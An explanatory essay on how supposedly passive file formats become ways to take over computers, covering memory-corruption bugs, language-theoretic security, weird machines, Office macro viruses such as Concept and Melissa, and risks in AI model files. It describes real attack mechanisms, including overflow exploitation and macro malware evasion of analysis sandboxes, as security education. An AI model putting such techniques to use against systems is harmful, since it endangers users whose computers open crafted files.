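# How passive file formats became ways to attack computers, and what this suggests for AI model files

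## How a data file can make a computer act

A data file is a stored sequence of bytes that a program reads to display, play or otherwise use what the bytes describe. People share letters, photographs, fonts and songs between computers as data files. They share AI models this way too. A developer saves the numbers that a model learned in training, and anyone with a copy of the file can run the model elsewhere. Attackers and security researchers have used office documents, PDFs, fonts, images, media files and, more recently, AI model files to take over the computers that opened them. These attacks disproved a long-held assumption, common even among engineers, that data files are passive and therefore different in kind from programs.

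A file format is the set of rules that determine which byte sequences form a valid file of a given kind and what those bytes mean. A parser is the part of a program that uses those rules to read the bytes and turn them into structures in memory.

### Memory and the program that reads the file

Nearly every computer in use keeps instructions and data in the same memory. Both are patterns of bits, and nothing in a pattern marks it as a machine instruction or a letter of the alphabet. *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an essay from Austria's national computer emergency response team, CERT.at, illustrates this with debuggers, the tools programmers use to inspect memory. The programmer has to specify how the debugger should interpret the bits before the display makes sense. The processor works without any such specification, so if something directs it to an address, it treats whatever bits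 are there as its next instruction.

A file on a disk has effects only through the program that reads it, and those effects depend on the program as much as on the bytes. In a harmless example from AI, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same model weights through several programs, with the same settings and on the same hardware. For one model, the score on a standard mathematics test differed by 16.6 percentage points between the best program and the worst. Nobody had tampered with anything; the programs processed the same numbers in slightly different ways. Whether a file is dangerous therefore depends partly on which program, and which version of it, opens the file.

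### Three routes from file to action

The simplest way for a data file to make a computer act is through a scripting language that the format includes by design. Microsoft Office documents can contain small programs called macros, and PDF files and SVG images can contain JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages. CERT.at classifies these features as bad design decisions, separate from programming errors. When a malicious macro runs, the software is working as specified, so the vendor has no bug to fix and can only remove the feature, turn it off by default, or warn users about it.

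Other formats contain instructions for a small interpreter, a program that carries out instructions supplied as data, even though a user would not recognise anything in them as a script. The instructions are often bytecode, a compact form meant for the interpreter rather than the processor. Many fonts include bytecode that adjusts the shapes of letters. A file in pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, is a list of instructions for rebuilding them. The danger depends on what the interpreter can do. If it can only move points around a grid, an attacker can do little with it unless it also has a bug. An attacker can do almost anything with an interpreter that can call any Python function.

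Saving objects as bytes is called serialization, and rebuilding them is called deserialization. Deserialization has a poor security record well outside AI. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a review of the attacks that Google tracked in 2025, observes that injection and deserialization flaws often let attackers run code reliably, without the complexity of attacks on memory.

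Those attacks on memory are the remaining route. The format may be as passive as its designers intended, but the parser contains an error, and an attacker can use carefully chosen bytes to exploit it and take control of the program. MITRE's *CWE-787*, an entry in a public catalogue of programming weaknesses, gives the example of a program that sets aside room for three identification numbers and then stores four, which the C language does not prevent.

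Suppose the three numbers belong in the memory cells at addresses 100, 101 and 102, and cell 103 holds 700, the address where the program will resume after storing them. The fourth write replaces 700 with 456. When the program finishes storing the numbers, it reads cell 103 and resumes at 456, so if the numbers came from a file, the person who made the file has chosen what the computer does next.

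This is an out-of-bounds write, in which a program writes past the end (or before the start) of the memory set aside for the data. An out-of-bounds read is the same mistake made when reading, and it can expose the contents of nearby memory. Memory corruption is the broader term for any case in which a program writes outside the intended memory or otherwise damages its own state.

In real programs, the mistake is more often in the arithmetic done on a size read from the file. Project Zero (2026), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, described such a case in a Dolby audio decoder that most makers of Android phones include. One field in the audio data gives the size of a block of metadata, and the format's specification sets no upper limit on it. Before reserving memory, the decoder rounds the size up to a multiple of eight. But a computer stores a number in a fixed number of bits, so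 rounding up one of the very largest values gives a result too large to store, an error called an integer overflow. In a single byte, for example, which can hold 0 to 255, 250 would round up to 256, which wraps round to 0. The decoder therefore reserves a tiny region of memory, then copies data into it with the original, enormous size as the limit.

A copy that long would normally crash the program, which is not much use to an attacker. In this decoder, a second length, also read from the file, ended the copy early, so the maker of the file could choose how many bytes went past the end and what they were.

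Attackers once had little left to do after overwriting an address. In 1995, according to *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird* from the security company Trail of Bits, Windows NT treated all readable memory as executable, so an attacker could put machine instructions in the data and jump to them. Microsoft later made data non-executable and began to place code at unpredictable addresses. Attackers adapted by stringing together fragments of code already in the program, which is one way of building what researchers call a weird machine. A cruder attack also gets around these defenses. MITRE notes that an overflow can change nearby variables, which may make the program behave dangerously without running any instructions supplied by the attacker.

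A file can use two of these routes at once. For example, a bug in a font's interpreter can let the font's bytecode write outside its own memory.

### The vocabulary of attack and defence

Arbitrary code execution means the attacker can make the victim's computer run any instructions the attacker chooses. It is the usual goal of attacks through older file formats, and *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the attacker's goal for model files too. The attacker's code starts with the permissions of the program that opened the file, so on an ordinary desktop it can often do everything the user can.

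A sandbox reduces those permissions by running code in a restricted process, which limits what the code can reach even after an attacker has taken it over. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, lists the file system and the network as the usual things to restrict. The Dolby decoder ran in a restricted process on Google's Pixel 9 phone, so an attacker who controlled the decoder did not yet control the phone. In the last post of its series, Project Zero (2026) explained that the full attack needed one more flaw, in a hardware driver that the restricted process could reach. The team found it remarkable that two defects were enough. A sandbox makes an attack harder, but how much harder depends on what its builders let the restricted process reach.

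An allowlist is a list of what a program will accept, and the program refuses everything else. A loader with an allowlist might rebuild numbers, strings and arrays and stop at any other type of object. The alternative, a list of known dangers, fails as soon as an attacker thinks of one its author missed. An allowlist can also fail if its author misjudges something dangerous as harmless and includes it.

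A memory-safe language manages memory itself, so the programmer "cannot introduce memory safety vulnerabilities", according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Java and Rust are examples, while C and C++ leave memory management to the programmer. In CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), CISA and the National Security Agency recommend memory-safe languages as the most comprehensive remedy for this class of flaw. MITRE cautions that programs in safe languages often call older native code, where the overflow can still happen.

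Programmers can also get part of the benefit without rewriting their code. Apple's devices use the same Dolby decoder, but the compiler inserted bounds checks into their version, and Project Zero had not managed to exploit the flaw there. None of this helps against the other two routes. For example, an interpreter with no memory bugs will still run a malicious script.

A zero-click exploit works when a file arrives, without any action by the victim. The Dolby flaw allowed one because Google's messaging app decodes incoming audio to transcribe it before anyone has opened the message. Project Zero points out that AI features like this, which make messages easier to search and understand, have increased the amount of code that a stranger can reach this way.

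A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone exploits or discloses before a fix is available. Charrier and colleagues use a narrower definition, counting only flaws that attackers exploited before a public patch. They found 90 of these in 2025, about 35% of them memory-safety problems. The figure covers all software, not just programs that open files, and excludes undetected cases. The Dolby flaw meets the broader definition, at least for Pixel owners, because Project Zero published it on 15 October 2025 and the phones had no fix until 5 January 2026.

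That flaw is identified as CVE-2025-54957. The CVE Program's *About CVE* describes a catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, with one record for each. The number lets people be sure they mean the same flaw, but it does not measure severity.

### What a model file contains

"Model file" is a loose term. The core of a model is its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which are stored in arrays called tensors. Running the model also requires a specification of what to multiply by what, and in which order. Digregorio and colleagues sort formats partly on this basis. Some formats contain everything a program needs to restore the model, while others contain only weights or settings, and the user must supply the rest. They also separate formats that serialize code objects directly from formats that describe the model's structure declaratively, as data.

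The missing information can come from several places. One is a configuration, which gives the dimensions of the model, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, the configuration is usually a small text file stored beside the weights, and the *Hub documentation* calls it the model's blueprint. The model's behaviour comes from the company's software library. *Hugging Face Model Repositories*, by the developer jifengwu2k (2026), describes how the library reads a model type from the configuration and looks up its own Python code for that type.

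Other formats also store the behaviour, as a computation graph, which lists operations and how the output of one feeds into the next. The SavedModel format of TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework from Google, contains such a graph. ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, also contains one but limits it to predefined operations.

GGUF, the format of the popular program llama.cpp, works differently. A GGUF file contains tensors and metadata, and the GGML project, which maintains the specification, intends this single file to hold everything a program needs to load the model. But the architectures are part of llama.cpp's own code, as *Llamas on the Web* (2026) notes. When llama.cpp loads a model, it reads the model type and builds the graph itself. *Challenging GPU Dominance* (2025) describes this step for the LLaMA family of models.

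Language models also need a tokenizer and a chat template. The tokenizer holds the vocabulary and rules for cutting text into tokens, the word fragments that the model handles as numbers. The chat template arranges a conversation, including its speakers, tools and attachments, into the one continuous text that a particular model expects. NobodyWho, a developer of software for running GGUF models, describes the template as a script in a templating language called Jinja2. It is stored in the metadata of the same file as the weights.

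Finally, a model may come with ordinary program code. If a model's architecture is too new for Hugging Face's library, its author can add Python files to the repository. A user who sets the option `trust_remote_code` to true then downloads and runs those files, as jifengwu2k shows.

AI model files could therefore make a computer act in all three ways, at least in principle. Python files are programs by design, templates and graphs are instructions for an interpreter, and a parser still has to read a file that contains only numbers.

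An inference engine is the software that loads a model file and runs the model. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence. A loader first puts the weights on the chosen hardware. When a request arrives, the engine splits the prompt into tokens, generates new tokens one at a time based on those before them, and converts the result back into text. Loading is the attractive step for an attacker because the parser processes the file before anyone sends the model a prompt. The engine uses a chat template later, when it has a conversation to format.

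Pape and colleagues counted 200 engines in January 2026. Python was the most common language among the open-source ones, but many were written in C or C++, where a parsing error can corrupt memory, or in Rust, which mostly prevents this. Developers had not changed the main code of 44 of the 200 for six months, so a flaw found in one of those might go unfixed for a long time. The engines are new and break often. Liu's team examined 929 bugs from five of them. These were ordinary faults, not attacks, but more than 35% had symptoms other than a crash, so testing a parser by feeding it odd files and watching only for crashes may miss some flaws.

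### Questions for each case

Nine cases make up the record, five from older formats and four from model files, and the same questions apply to each.

- What was the format for?
- What made it able to act: a scripting language, an interpreter, or an error in a parser?
- What did attackers do with it, as opposed to what researchers showed to be possible?
- Which defence worked?
- What could an attacker still do once that defence was in place?

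## Language-theoretic security and weird machines

Two connected theories explain much of how a data file can take control of a computer. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, concerns the point where a program accepts or rejects an input. The theory of weird machines covers what an attacker can do after a crafted input puts the program into a state its designers did not plan for. Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus, Michael Locasto and Anna Shubina published early accounts of both theories within weeks of each other in late 2011.

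### Valid input as a formal language

A formal language is a set of strings. The set of byte sequences that form valid PNG images is a language, and the rules of the PNG format are its grammar. A recogniser is a procedure that decides whether an input belongs to a language.

Every program that reads files contains some sort of recogniser, but programmers often don't write it as a separate piece. A page of LangSec slogans calls the usual result a "shotgun parser", in which checks are scattered through the program and mixed in with the code that does the work. An image viewer built like this might check the width, reserve memory, start decoding, and only then check the height and reject it. By then it has already acted on data it hadn't fully checked.

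Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, proposed that programmers define valid input as a formal language and use a proper parser for that language to reject everything else. On the LangSec view, the parser must finish checking the input before any other code touches it. Designers should also keep the language as simple as the task allows, because a more complex language needs a more powerful parser, and an attacker who misuses the parser gains its computing power. Sassaman and colleagues therefore treat computing power as a privilege that designers should grant sparingly, like permission to read a file.

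### From regular to Turing-complete

"Simple" has a precise meaning here, based on a hierarchy of languages that the linguist Noam Chomsky devised in the 1950s. Computer scientists now describe each level by the kind of machine that can recognise its languages. *Seventy Years of Parsing* (Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith, 2026) sets out the classical levels and several newer ones.

A program can recognise a regular language using a fixed amount of memory. It reads one symbol at a time and tracks which of a fixed number of states it is in. Web addresses are an example of a regular language. A language that allows brackets nested to any depth is not regular, because the program would have to count the open brackets, and there is no limit to how many there could be.

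A context-free language also needs a stack, a pile of symbols where the machine can reach only the top one. With a stack, the machine can match nested brackets by adding a symbol for each opening bracket and removing one for each closing bracket. JSON, a common text format for structured data, is context-free. A context-sensitive language, one level up, needs working memory that is proportional to the length of the input and that the machine can read and rewrite freely.

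Recognising the languages at the top requires a Turing machine, which is the mathematical model of a general-purpose computer with unlimited memory. A format or programming language is Turing-complete if it can express any computation that such a machine can carry out, as JavaScript can.

For the most expressive languages, validity can be undecidable, which means no program can give the right answer for every input. The standard example is the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a script will eventually finish. Someone could then write a script that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the answer is "finishes", and stops if the answer is "never finishes". The checker would be wrong about that script, so no such checker can exist.

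File formats run into this problem when they contain scripts. Lucas and colleagues give PDF as an example. A program can check that the JavaScript inside a PDF follows the rules of JavaScript's grammar. But if a PDF counts as valid only when its script runs without error, then checking validity is undecidable. (Theorists use "recogniser" more loosely, for a procedure that may run forever on invalid input, and call one that always answers a "decider". A security check has to be a decider.)

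Sassaman and colleagues think undecidability explains why some formats produce a seemingly endless stream of zero-days, and why no amount of testing seems to help. This probably overstates what the theorem shows. Undecidability rules out a perfect check for the whole language, under one definition of validity. A PDF viewer can still refuse every file that contains a script, or stop any script after one second. Either rule is easy to enforce, although it will block some files or scripts that users want.

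### The length field

A much simpler construct, the length field, also causes trouble. It is a number in a file that gives the size of some other part, usually the data that follows it. Lucas and colleagues reduce it to a toy language in which each string is a number followed by that many copies of the letter *a*. "3aaa" and "6aaaaaa" are valid, but "2aaa" and "4a" are not. Although these strings are easy to check, no context-free grammar describes the language.

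A machine with a fixed number of states isn't enough, because the number it has to remember can be arbitrarily large. A stack can grow, but a machine with a single stack can recognize only context-free languages. By a theorem called the pumping lemma, every long enough string in such a language contains one or two short pieces, close together, that can be repeated any number of times, and the result is still in the language. If there are two pieces, both must be repeated the same number of times. With nested brackets, the pieces are an opening bracket and its partner, so "((x))" can grow into "(((x)))" and so on.

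In a very long string from the toy language, repeating only letters or only digits breaks the match between the number and the letters, so each repetition has to add some of both. But one extra zero turns 1,000 into 10,000, which requires 9,000 more letters, and the next zero requires 90,000 more. Repeating a fixed piece adds the same number of letters every time, so the number and the letters stop matching, and the language is therefore not context-free.

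A context-sensitive recogniser can handle a length field because it has enough memory to store the number and count down. Sassaman and colleagues note that any format in which the value of one element affects the structure of another is at least context-sensitive. According to Lucas and colleagues, the known methods for recognising context-sensitive languages in general can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the input, but length fields don't need such general methods. In 2017 researchers defined a new class, the calc-regular languages, that handles length fields in time proportional to the size of the input.

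Real length fields have a fixed number of bits, so the language is finite and a lookup table could recognise it. Lucas and colleagues accept this but point out that the table would often have more entries than there are atoms in the universe. Of the eleven common formats and protocols they classified, only two, JSON and web addresses, were context-free. A designer who kept to the lower levels of the classical hierarchy would have to give up nearly every binary format in use.

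The string "2aaa" also shows why real bugs often involve length fields. The file gives the length twice, once as a number and once through the data itself. If one part of a program reserves room for two letters and another part copies all three, the program writes out of bounds.

*What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) studies ten vulnerabilities from the summer of 2020, several of which follow this pattern. One was in Treck's networking software, which runs on hundreds of millions of embedded devices. When the software looked up an internet name, an attacker could send it a record whose stated length was too small for the name the software built from the data. Another, called SigRed, had been in Windows for 17 years. Windows calculated a record's length as a 16-bit number, which cannot exceed 65,535, but an attacker could use compression to make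 a valid record that expanded beyond that. In software for Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips, one piece of code treated a length as a number that could be negative and another did not, so a huge length passed the size check as a negative number.

### When two parsers disagree

A parser differential occurs when two programs interpret the same bytes differently. An attacker can exploit the difference when one program makes a security decision about the input and another acts on it, without either program crashing or corrupting memory.

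Sassaman and colleagues describe an attack of this kind on the certificates that prove a website's identity. An attacker who owned badguy.com asked a certificate authority to certify a name made up of "www.paypal.com", a zero byte, and ".badguy.com". The authority's software read the whole name, which was under the attacker's domain, and signed the certificate. Some browsers followed the C language's convention that a zero byte ends a string, so they read the certificate as proof that the site was www.paypal.com.

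Ali and colleagues give a later example, Psychic Paper, which affected iPhones. An iPhone app comes with a list of permissions written in XML, a text format. Apple's system used at least four different XML parsers, which handled slightly malformed comment marks differently. An attacker could write permissions that some parsers skipped as a comment and others treated as real, giving an app powers that Apple had never approved.

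The obvious remedy is to prove that the two parsers accept the same language. This is possible for regular languages and for deterministic context-free languages, where the recogniser never has more than one possible next step. The problem is undecidable for context-free languages in general. Lucas and colleagues note that a stricter question is decidable, namely whether two context-free grammars always produce the same structure. That is often the better question for security, but answering it doesn't help with formats that are not context-free.

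Sassaman and colleagues apply this to security scanners. To catch every attack, a scanner has to read a file exactly as the program it protects will, including that program's mistakes. In their view, putting a scanner in front of a weak parser replaces one unsolvable problem with another. They also criticise Jon Postel's rule from the early internet to "be liberal in what you accept from others". A parser that accepts broken input has to guess what the sender meant, and two parsers may guess differently.

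### Weird machines

The term "weird machine" describes what an attacker gains when their input gets past the checks. It comes from a 2009 talk, according to *What are Weird Machines?*, a page hosted by Dartmouth College. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) traced the idea through the history of attacks on memory.

In the classic attack of the 1990s, the program jumped to instructions in the attacker's data. Bratus and colleagues stress that the target's own code delivered the attack, a point that many readers of the early tutorials missed. The program's copying loop wrote the attacker's bytes into place, and its normal return from a function made the jump. In 1997 a researcher known as Solar Designer showed that attackers could leave out their own instructions and use standard library code already in memory. By 2000 others were chaining such fragments together, and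 one of them, Gerardo Richarte, described how to write almost any program this way.

Attackers can borrow even a program's memory allocator, the code that hands out regions of memory and takes them back. One well-known allocator linked its free regions into a list and stored the links next to the program's data, where an overflow could overwrite them. When the program later released a region, the allocator updated the list and wrote four bytes chosen by the attacker to an address the attacker had also chosen. The attacker could thus use a bookkeeping routine as a command for moving data, which Bratus and colleagues call a "weird instruction".

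An attacker who has several weird instructions can write programs with them. FORCEDENTRY, an attack through the JBIG2 image format, built a small computer out of image operations. Bratus and colleagues compare a working exploit to a constructive proof, because it shows that a system can perform a computation people thought impossible by making the system perform it.

Thomas Dullien's 2017 paper *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* supplies the precise definitions that the descriptions above lack. Dullien begins with the program the developer meant to write and models it as a state machine, a set of possible situations, or states, with rules for how each input leads from one to the next. This intended machine exists only as an idea, and the developer writes code to emulate it on a real processor, whose memory can take on far more configurations than the intended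 machine has states.

Dullien sorts those configurations into three groups. A sane state corresponds to a state of the intended machine. A transitory state occurs partway through a normal step and always leads back to a sane state. All other configurations are weird states. Programming errors are probably the most common cause of weird states, but faulty hardware can also cause them.

A program in a weird state usually keeps applying the operations that the developer wrote for sane states, and each new input triggers another of them. The inputs work as instructions, and the program's operations are the instruction set. Dullien calls this accidental computer a weird machine. To exploit a program, an attacker puts it into a useful sane state, moves it from there into a weird one, and then sends inputs until it violates a security property. Because nobody designed the instruction set, the attacker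 has to discover it along the way.

*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) objects that state machines hide the abstractions in the original source code, such as data structures and the guarantees of the programming language. The objection seems fair for large programs, which have too many states for anyone to list. However, Dullien was able to use the model to prove a result about a small program.

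### One program written two ways

Dullien's example is a server that stores secrets. A user sends a password and a secret, both 32-bit numbers, and the server stores the pair. It holds at most 5,000 pairs. Anyone who later sends the same password receives the secret, and the server then deletes the pair. The security property is that an attacker can do no better than guess passwords, of which there are about 4.3 billion.

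Dullien wrote the server in two ways and let the attacker pause the program once, at any moment, and flip a single bit of memory. The attacker can flip any bit except those in the first seven cells, which stand for the processor's registers.

One version uses linked lists, which save the program from searching all of its storage. Each record takes up three cells: a password, a secret, and a link that gives the position of another record. The attacker stores and removes a few pairs until one of the attacker's records sits just before the victim's. Then the attacker flips the lowest bit of a link that points to this record, so that it points one cell too far. The program now reads the cells out of step:

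| Cell | What the developer intended | How the program reads it after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacker's password | Skipped |
| 2 | Attacker's secret | Password |
| 3 | Attacker's link | Secret |
| 4 | Victim's password | Link |
| 5 | Victim's secret | Not part of this record |

The attacker sends the number in cell 2 as a password. The program finds a match, prints cell 3 and deletes the record. To delete a record, it writes the position of the next free record into the link cell, which is now cell 4. This replaces the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict, 12 in Dullien's example. The attacker sends 12 and receives the victim's secret.

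The other version keeps the pairs in one row of 10,000 cells instead of linking them, and searches the row from the start each time. Dullien proved that the flip gives an attacker almost no advantage in this version.

Most flips just change one bit of a stored password or secret. An attacker who knows the password could have made the same change without the flip, by withdrawing the secret and storing an altered pair. An attacker who doesn't know it faces a new password that is as hard to guess as the old one. Two kinds of flip do lead to weird states. One gives two pairs the same password, and the other turns a secret into zero, which the intended machine never stores. But even without the flip, an attacker could obtain any output that these states allow. Imitating the flip may require filling up to 4,999 earlier slots with dummy pairs and then emptying them, which takes at most 10,000 extra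 messages, a negligible number compared with the 4.3 billion possible passwords.

The proof covers one flip in a tiny program that is otherwise correct, and Dullien thinks programs that resist exploitation are the exception. Even so, the comparison shows that how far an attacker gets depends on both the fault and the data structures around it. The safer version is also slower, and real parsers use links and pointers heavily for speed.

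The result also counts against some popular defences. Control-flow integrity, which stops a program from jumping to places that its code does not allow, would not have stopped this attack, because the linked-list server never made such a jump. Dullien compares blocking one attack technique to banning one idiom in a programming language. An attacker has to find another idiom, but can then reuse it. Dullien prefers defences that detect corrupted memory in general and shut the program down.

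### Objections to LangSec

Every message in the attack on the linked-list server was valid, so a perfect recogniser would have accepted them all. The problem began with a hardware fault. A critic of LangSec can similarly argue that many flaws in ordinary software have nothing to do with invalid input.

The ten vulnerabilities from 2020 give this some support. In three of them, the program acted on malformed input that a recogniser would have rejected, which is the problem LangSec was designed to prevent. In the largest group, the input was valid but the program could not handle it. This group includes SigRed, the Snapdragon flaw and a bug that made some Android phones restart endlessly when their owners set a particular photograph as wallpaper. One pixel in the photograph caused an overflow when the phone converted the image's colours.

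Ali and colleagues reply that the developers had specified the wrong language, and should either narrow it to the inputs that the program handles correctly or repair the program. The principle is sound, but narrowing the language correctly requires knowing which valid inputs break the program, which means finding the bugs. Ali and colleagues say that better tools for this are needed. They also concede that LangSec cannot prevent integer overflows, or the use of memory after the program has released it, unless an invalid input triggers them. The Dolby attack, for example, would have passed a strict check against the audio format's specification, which set no limit on the size field.

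The study is only modest evidence in either direction. LangSec researchers conducted it and chose the ten cases themselves. They argued that a grammar would have stopped certain flaws, but they did not build the parsers to test this.

In *LangSec revisited*, Erik Poll (2018) raised a friendlier objection from within the field, that LangSec research concentrates on parser bugs and neglects attacks in which every parser works correctly. For example, a website may pass a visitor's text to a database, which then carries out commands hidden in the text. Poll puts malicious Office macros in the same class and notes that attackers often prefer them to parser bugs, because macros are easier to write and do not depend on a flaw in a particular viewer.

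LangSec's principle of minimal power is a better answer here because it applies whether or not a parser has a bug. By 2005 Patterson had already built Dejector, a tool that derived a restricted grammar for database queries. The grammar accepted only queries with the same structure as those the application was known to need, so an injected command would fail to parse.

The objection that people want powerful formats is harder to answer. Bratus and colleagues recall the "Good Times" hoax, a warning about an email that would harm the computer of anyone who read it. Experts laughed because email was plain text, which could not do that. A few years later Microsoft promoted email with web-style formatting and active content, which users and vendors had wanted, and the warning became reasonable advice. Ali and colleagues meet the same problem in an attack that changes what a PDF displays after someone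 has signed it. A viewer could reject every document changed after signing, but they think this may be too harsh, because people need to fill in forms that someone else has already approved.

Sassaman and colleagues would allow such features, but they ask designers to treat each increase in a format's power as a security risk and assess it formally. This advice gives engineers a reason to question a feature, though it seems unlikely to outweigh commercial demand very often.

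Memory-safe languages pose a different challenge, because they prevent memory corruption without anyone writing a grammar. Sassaman and colleagues reply that all the vulnerabilities they discuss could also appear in languages with built-in security mechanisms. This seems too strong for buffer overflows, at least in a language that checks every memory access, but it is right about the PayPal certificate and database injection, which involve no memory error. Poll uses text strings as an example. A language can guarantee that a string never overflows, but the string might still be a file name, a web address or a database command, and different parsers will treat it differently. The two approaches address different flaws, and a programmer can use both.

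LangSec's practical record is limited but encouraging. LangSec researchers report that they wrote a parser for DNP3, a complicated protocol for controlling industrial equipment. It withstood advanced fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs, while other implementations did not. Such parsers need not be slow, either. Lucas and colleagues describe Nail, a 2014 toolkit that generates parsers from grammars, and its developers used it to build an unzip program that could outperform existing ones. But in 2021, Ali and colleagues found that developers had adopted little of this, and that nobody had studied whether the tools were easy enough to use.

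## Office macros: documents that carry programs

A macro is a small program that automates work in an application such as Word or Excel. An accountant might use one to combine figures from twelve monthly spreadsheets into an annual summary. Attackers have used macros against Office users since 1995, without needing to exploit a bug in Office.

### Why Microsoft put a language in documents

Early macros did little more than replay keystrokes, but Microsoft gave its customers real programming languages. Word 6 came with WordBasic, which *Introduction to Macro Viruses* describes as ordinary BASIC with hundreds of extensions for tasks such as replacing text and opening windows. According to Microsoft, Excel got its own macro language in 1992 and Visual Basic for Applications (VBA) in 1993. By Office 97, Word used VBA too.

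No vendor could build every feature that every business wanted, and a language let customers build their own. With the program inside the document, a colleague who received the spreadsheet also received the working tool. (PDF's designers made a similar choice with JavaScript, as did the developers of Keras, a software library for building AI models, with its Lambda layers.)

VBA is Turing-complete, but its reach matters more for security. A macro can delete the user's files, start other programs and send email.

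Even so, a macro that waits for the user to run it is of limited use to an attacker. CIAC's *Winword Macro Viruses* (1996), a bulletin from the US Department of Energy's incident response team, identifies automatic execution as the feature that made macro viruses possible. Word ran any macro named AutoOpen when the user opened the document containing it. If a macro had the same name as a menu command, such as FileSave, Word ran the macro instead of the command. Microsoft had turned both behaviors on by default, and CIAC found them difficult to turn off.

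### Concept

The first widespread macro virus, Concept, appeared in the summer of 1995. It relied on Normal.dot, a template that Word loads every time it starts. Wells's July 1996 analysis, *Concept*, describes how the virus spread in two phases.

When a user opened an infected document, Word ran its AutoOpen macro, which copied the virus into Normal.dot. From then on, whenever the user saved a new document, or an old one under a new name, Word ran the virus's FileSaveAs macro instead of its own command. The macro showed the usual dialog box and also added the virus to the document. The next person to open that document caught the virus too.

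Concept did no deliberate damage. Its PayLoad macro contained only the comment "That's enough to prove my point." The virus was meant to count its generations and display the number, but it saved the count under one name and looked it up under another, so it always displayed 1.

Microsoft helped Concept spread. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* reported that the company had sent the virus to hardware makers on a CD-ROM for testing Windows 95. Digital Equipment Corporation also shipped it on a disc. Within a year, Wells judged Concept the most common virus in the world.

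Antivirus companies were slow to catch up. In a test published in July 1996, eight of 24 scanners missed Concept in their default mode. To find a macro, a scanner had to parse Word's file format, which was partly undocumented and much more complicated than an ordinary program's. Sassaman and colleagues later described the general problem, which is that a scanner has to read a file the same way as the program it protects.

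Before Concept, experts commonly said that viruses do not infect data files. Wells thought the statement was still defensible, since a Word file holds text and macros in separate parts and the virus altered only the macros. He was technically right, but the distinction was little help to someone who received a single file and wanted to read it. CIAC more practically advised people to treat documents like programs and scan them before opening them.

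### Melissa

Microsoft's first remedy was a set of macros that installed itself in Normal.dot, as the viruses did. When a document contained macros, Microsoft's macros let the user open it anyway, remove its macros first, or cancel. CIAC hoped that future software would include a warning and an easy way to disable macros, and predicted that this would make macro viruses "go away very quickly".

Word 97 had both. On 26 March 1999, reports of a virus called Melissa began to reach CERT (1999), the emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. The virus arrived as a Word document attached to an email, usually from someone the recipient knew. If the user opened the document and macros were enabled, the macro took these steps:

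1. It lowered Word's security settings so that Word would run later macros without a warning.
2. It used Microsoft's email program, Outlook, to send an infected document to the first 50 entries in each of the user's address books.
3. It copied itself into Normal.dot, and from there into new documents.

With 50 recipients, an attack like this can grow even if most people are careful. If two of the 50 open the document and allow the macro, the number of newly infected computers doubles at each step. An address book entry could also be a mailing list with hundreds of members.

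By the following Monday, Melissa had reached more than 100,000 computers, according to CERT, which had first-hand reports from over 300 organisations. One site received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes, and some sites had to shut down their email. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that Microsoft was among the companies hit. Melissa could also leak confidential files, because once it had infected a user's own documents, it might send one of them instead of the original.

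CERT knew of no new vulnerability that the virus exploited. The macro used Outlook and changed Word's settings through functions Microsoft had provided for programmers. Once a user allowed a macro to run, it could turn off the warnings about later ones.

In May 1999 a simple parser differential gave the virus another way past scanners. Many scanners did not check Rich Text Format (RTF) files for macros, because the format cannot contain them. People began to receive infected Word documents whose names ended in .rtf. Those scanners skipped the documents because of their names, but Word recognized the format from the contents and loaded the macros.

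### The "Enable Content" button

For more than two decades, Office's main defence against macros was a prompt that let the user decide whether to run them. Later versions disabled macros when opening a document and showed a yellow bar with a button marked "Enable Content". One click ran the macros and marked the file as trusted, so the bar did not appear the next time it was opened.

Users had no good way to decide whether to enable macros. Judging whether a macro is safe requires reading its code, and most people only wanted to see what the document said. Attackers therefore wrote documents that told readers to click the enable button to view the contents. In its own guidance, Microsoft rates this default setting, which leaves the choice to the user, as only partial protection.

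Administrators could use a stronger setting, which blocked macros in files from the internet without offering users a choice. Vumetric's *How to auto block macros in Microsoft Office docs from the internet* (2022) dates the setting to 2016, but Sophos, a security company, pointed out in 2022 that it was still off by default.

### The return of Excel 4.0 macros

Microsoft improved detection in 2018 by connecting VBA to the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI), which lets an application ask antivirus software to check something while it runs. Attackers responded by going back to XLM, Excel's macro language from 1992, which Excel still supported. XLM is also called Excel 4.0 or XL4.

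An Excel 4.0 macro is a column of formulas on a special sheet. Excel starts at a designated cell and runs the formulas down the column until it reaches a formula that stops the macro or jumps to another cell. The formulas can start other programs, or write new formulas into other cells and run them. Code in this form is hard to inspect. Office stores VBA in a separate part of the file, but attackers could scatter Excel 4.0 formulas across a sheet that looked empty.

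*SYMBEXCEL* (Ruaro, Pagani and colleagues, 2022) describes how elaborate these macros became. In one example, the macro checks whether the computer has a mouse and sound, which an automated analysis system may lack, and quits if either is missing. It then uses the day as part of a key to decode its remaining instructions, so an analyst who runs it on the wrong day gets gibberish. Other files broke the parsers in analysis tools but opened normally in Excel.

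Ruaro and colleagues built a tool that treats facts such as the date as unknowns, follows each path an Excel 4.0 macro could take, and works out which values produce meaningful instructions. It decoded 23,931 of 24,537 malicious samples, while existing tools decoded 12,375. On the samples that relied most heavily on such facts, it decoded 7,239 and existing tools decoded 410. The result is impressive, but the tool is for malware analysts, and few office workers needed these macros at all.

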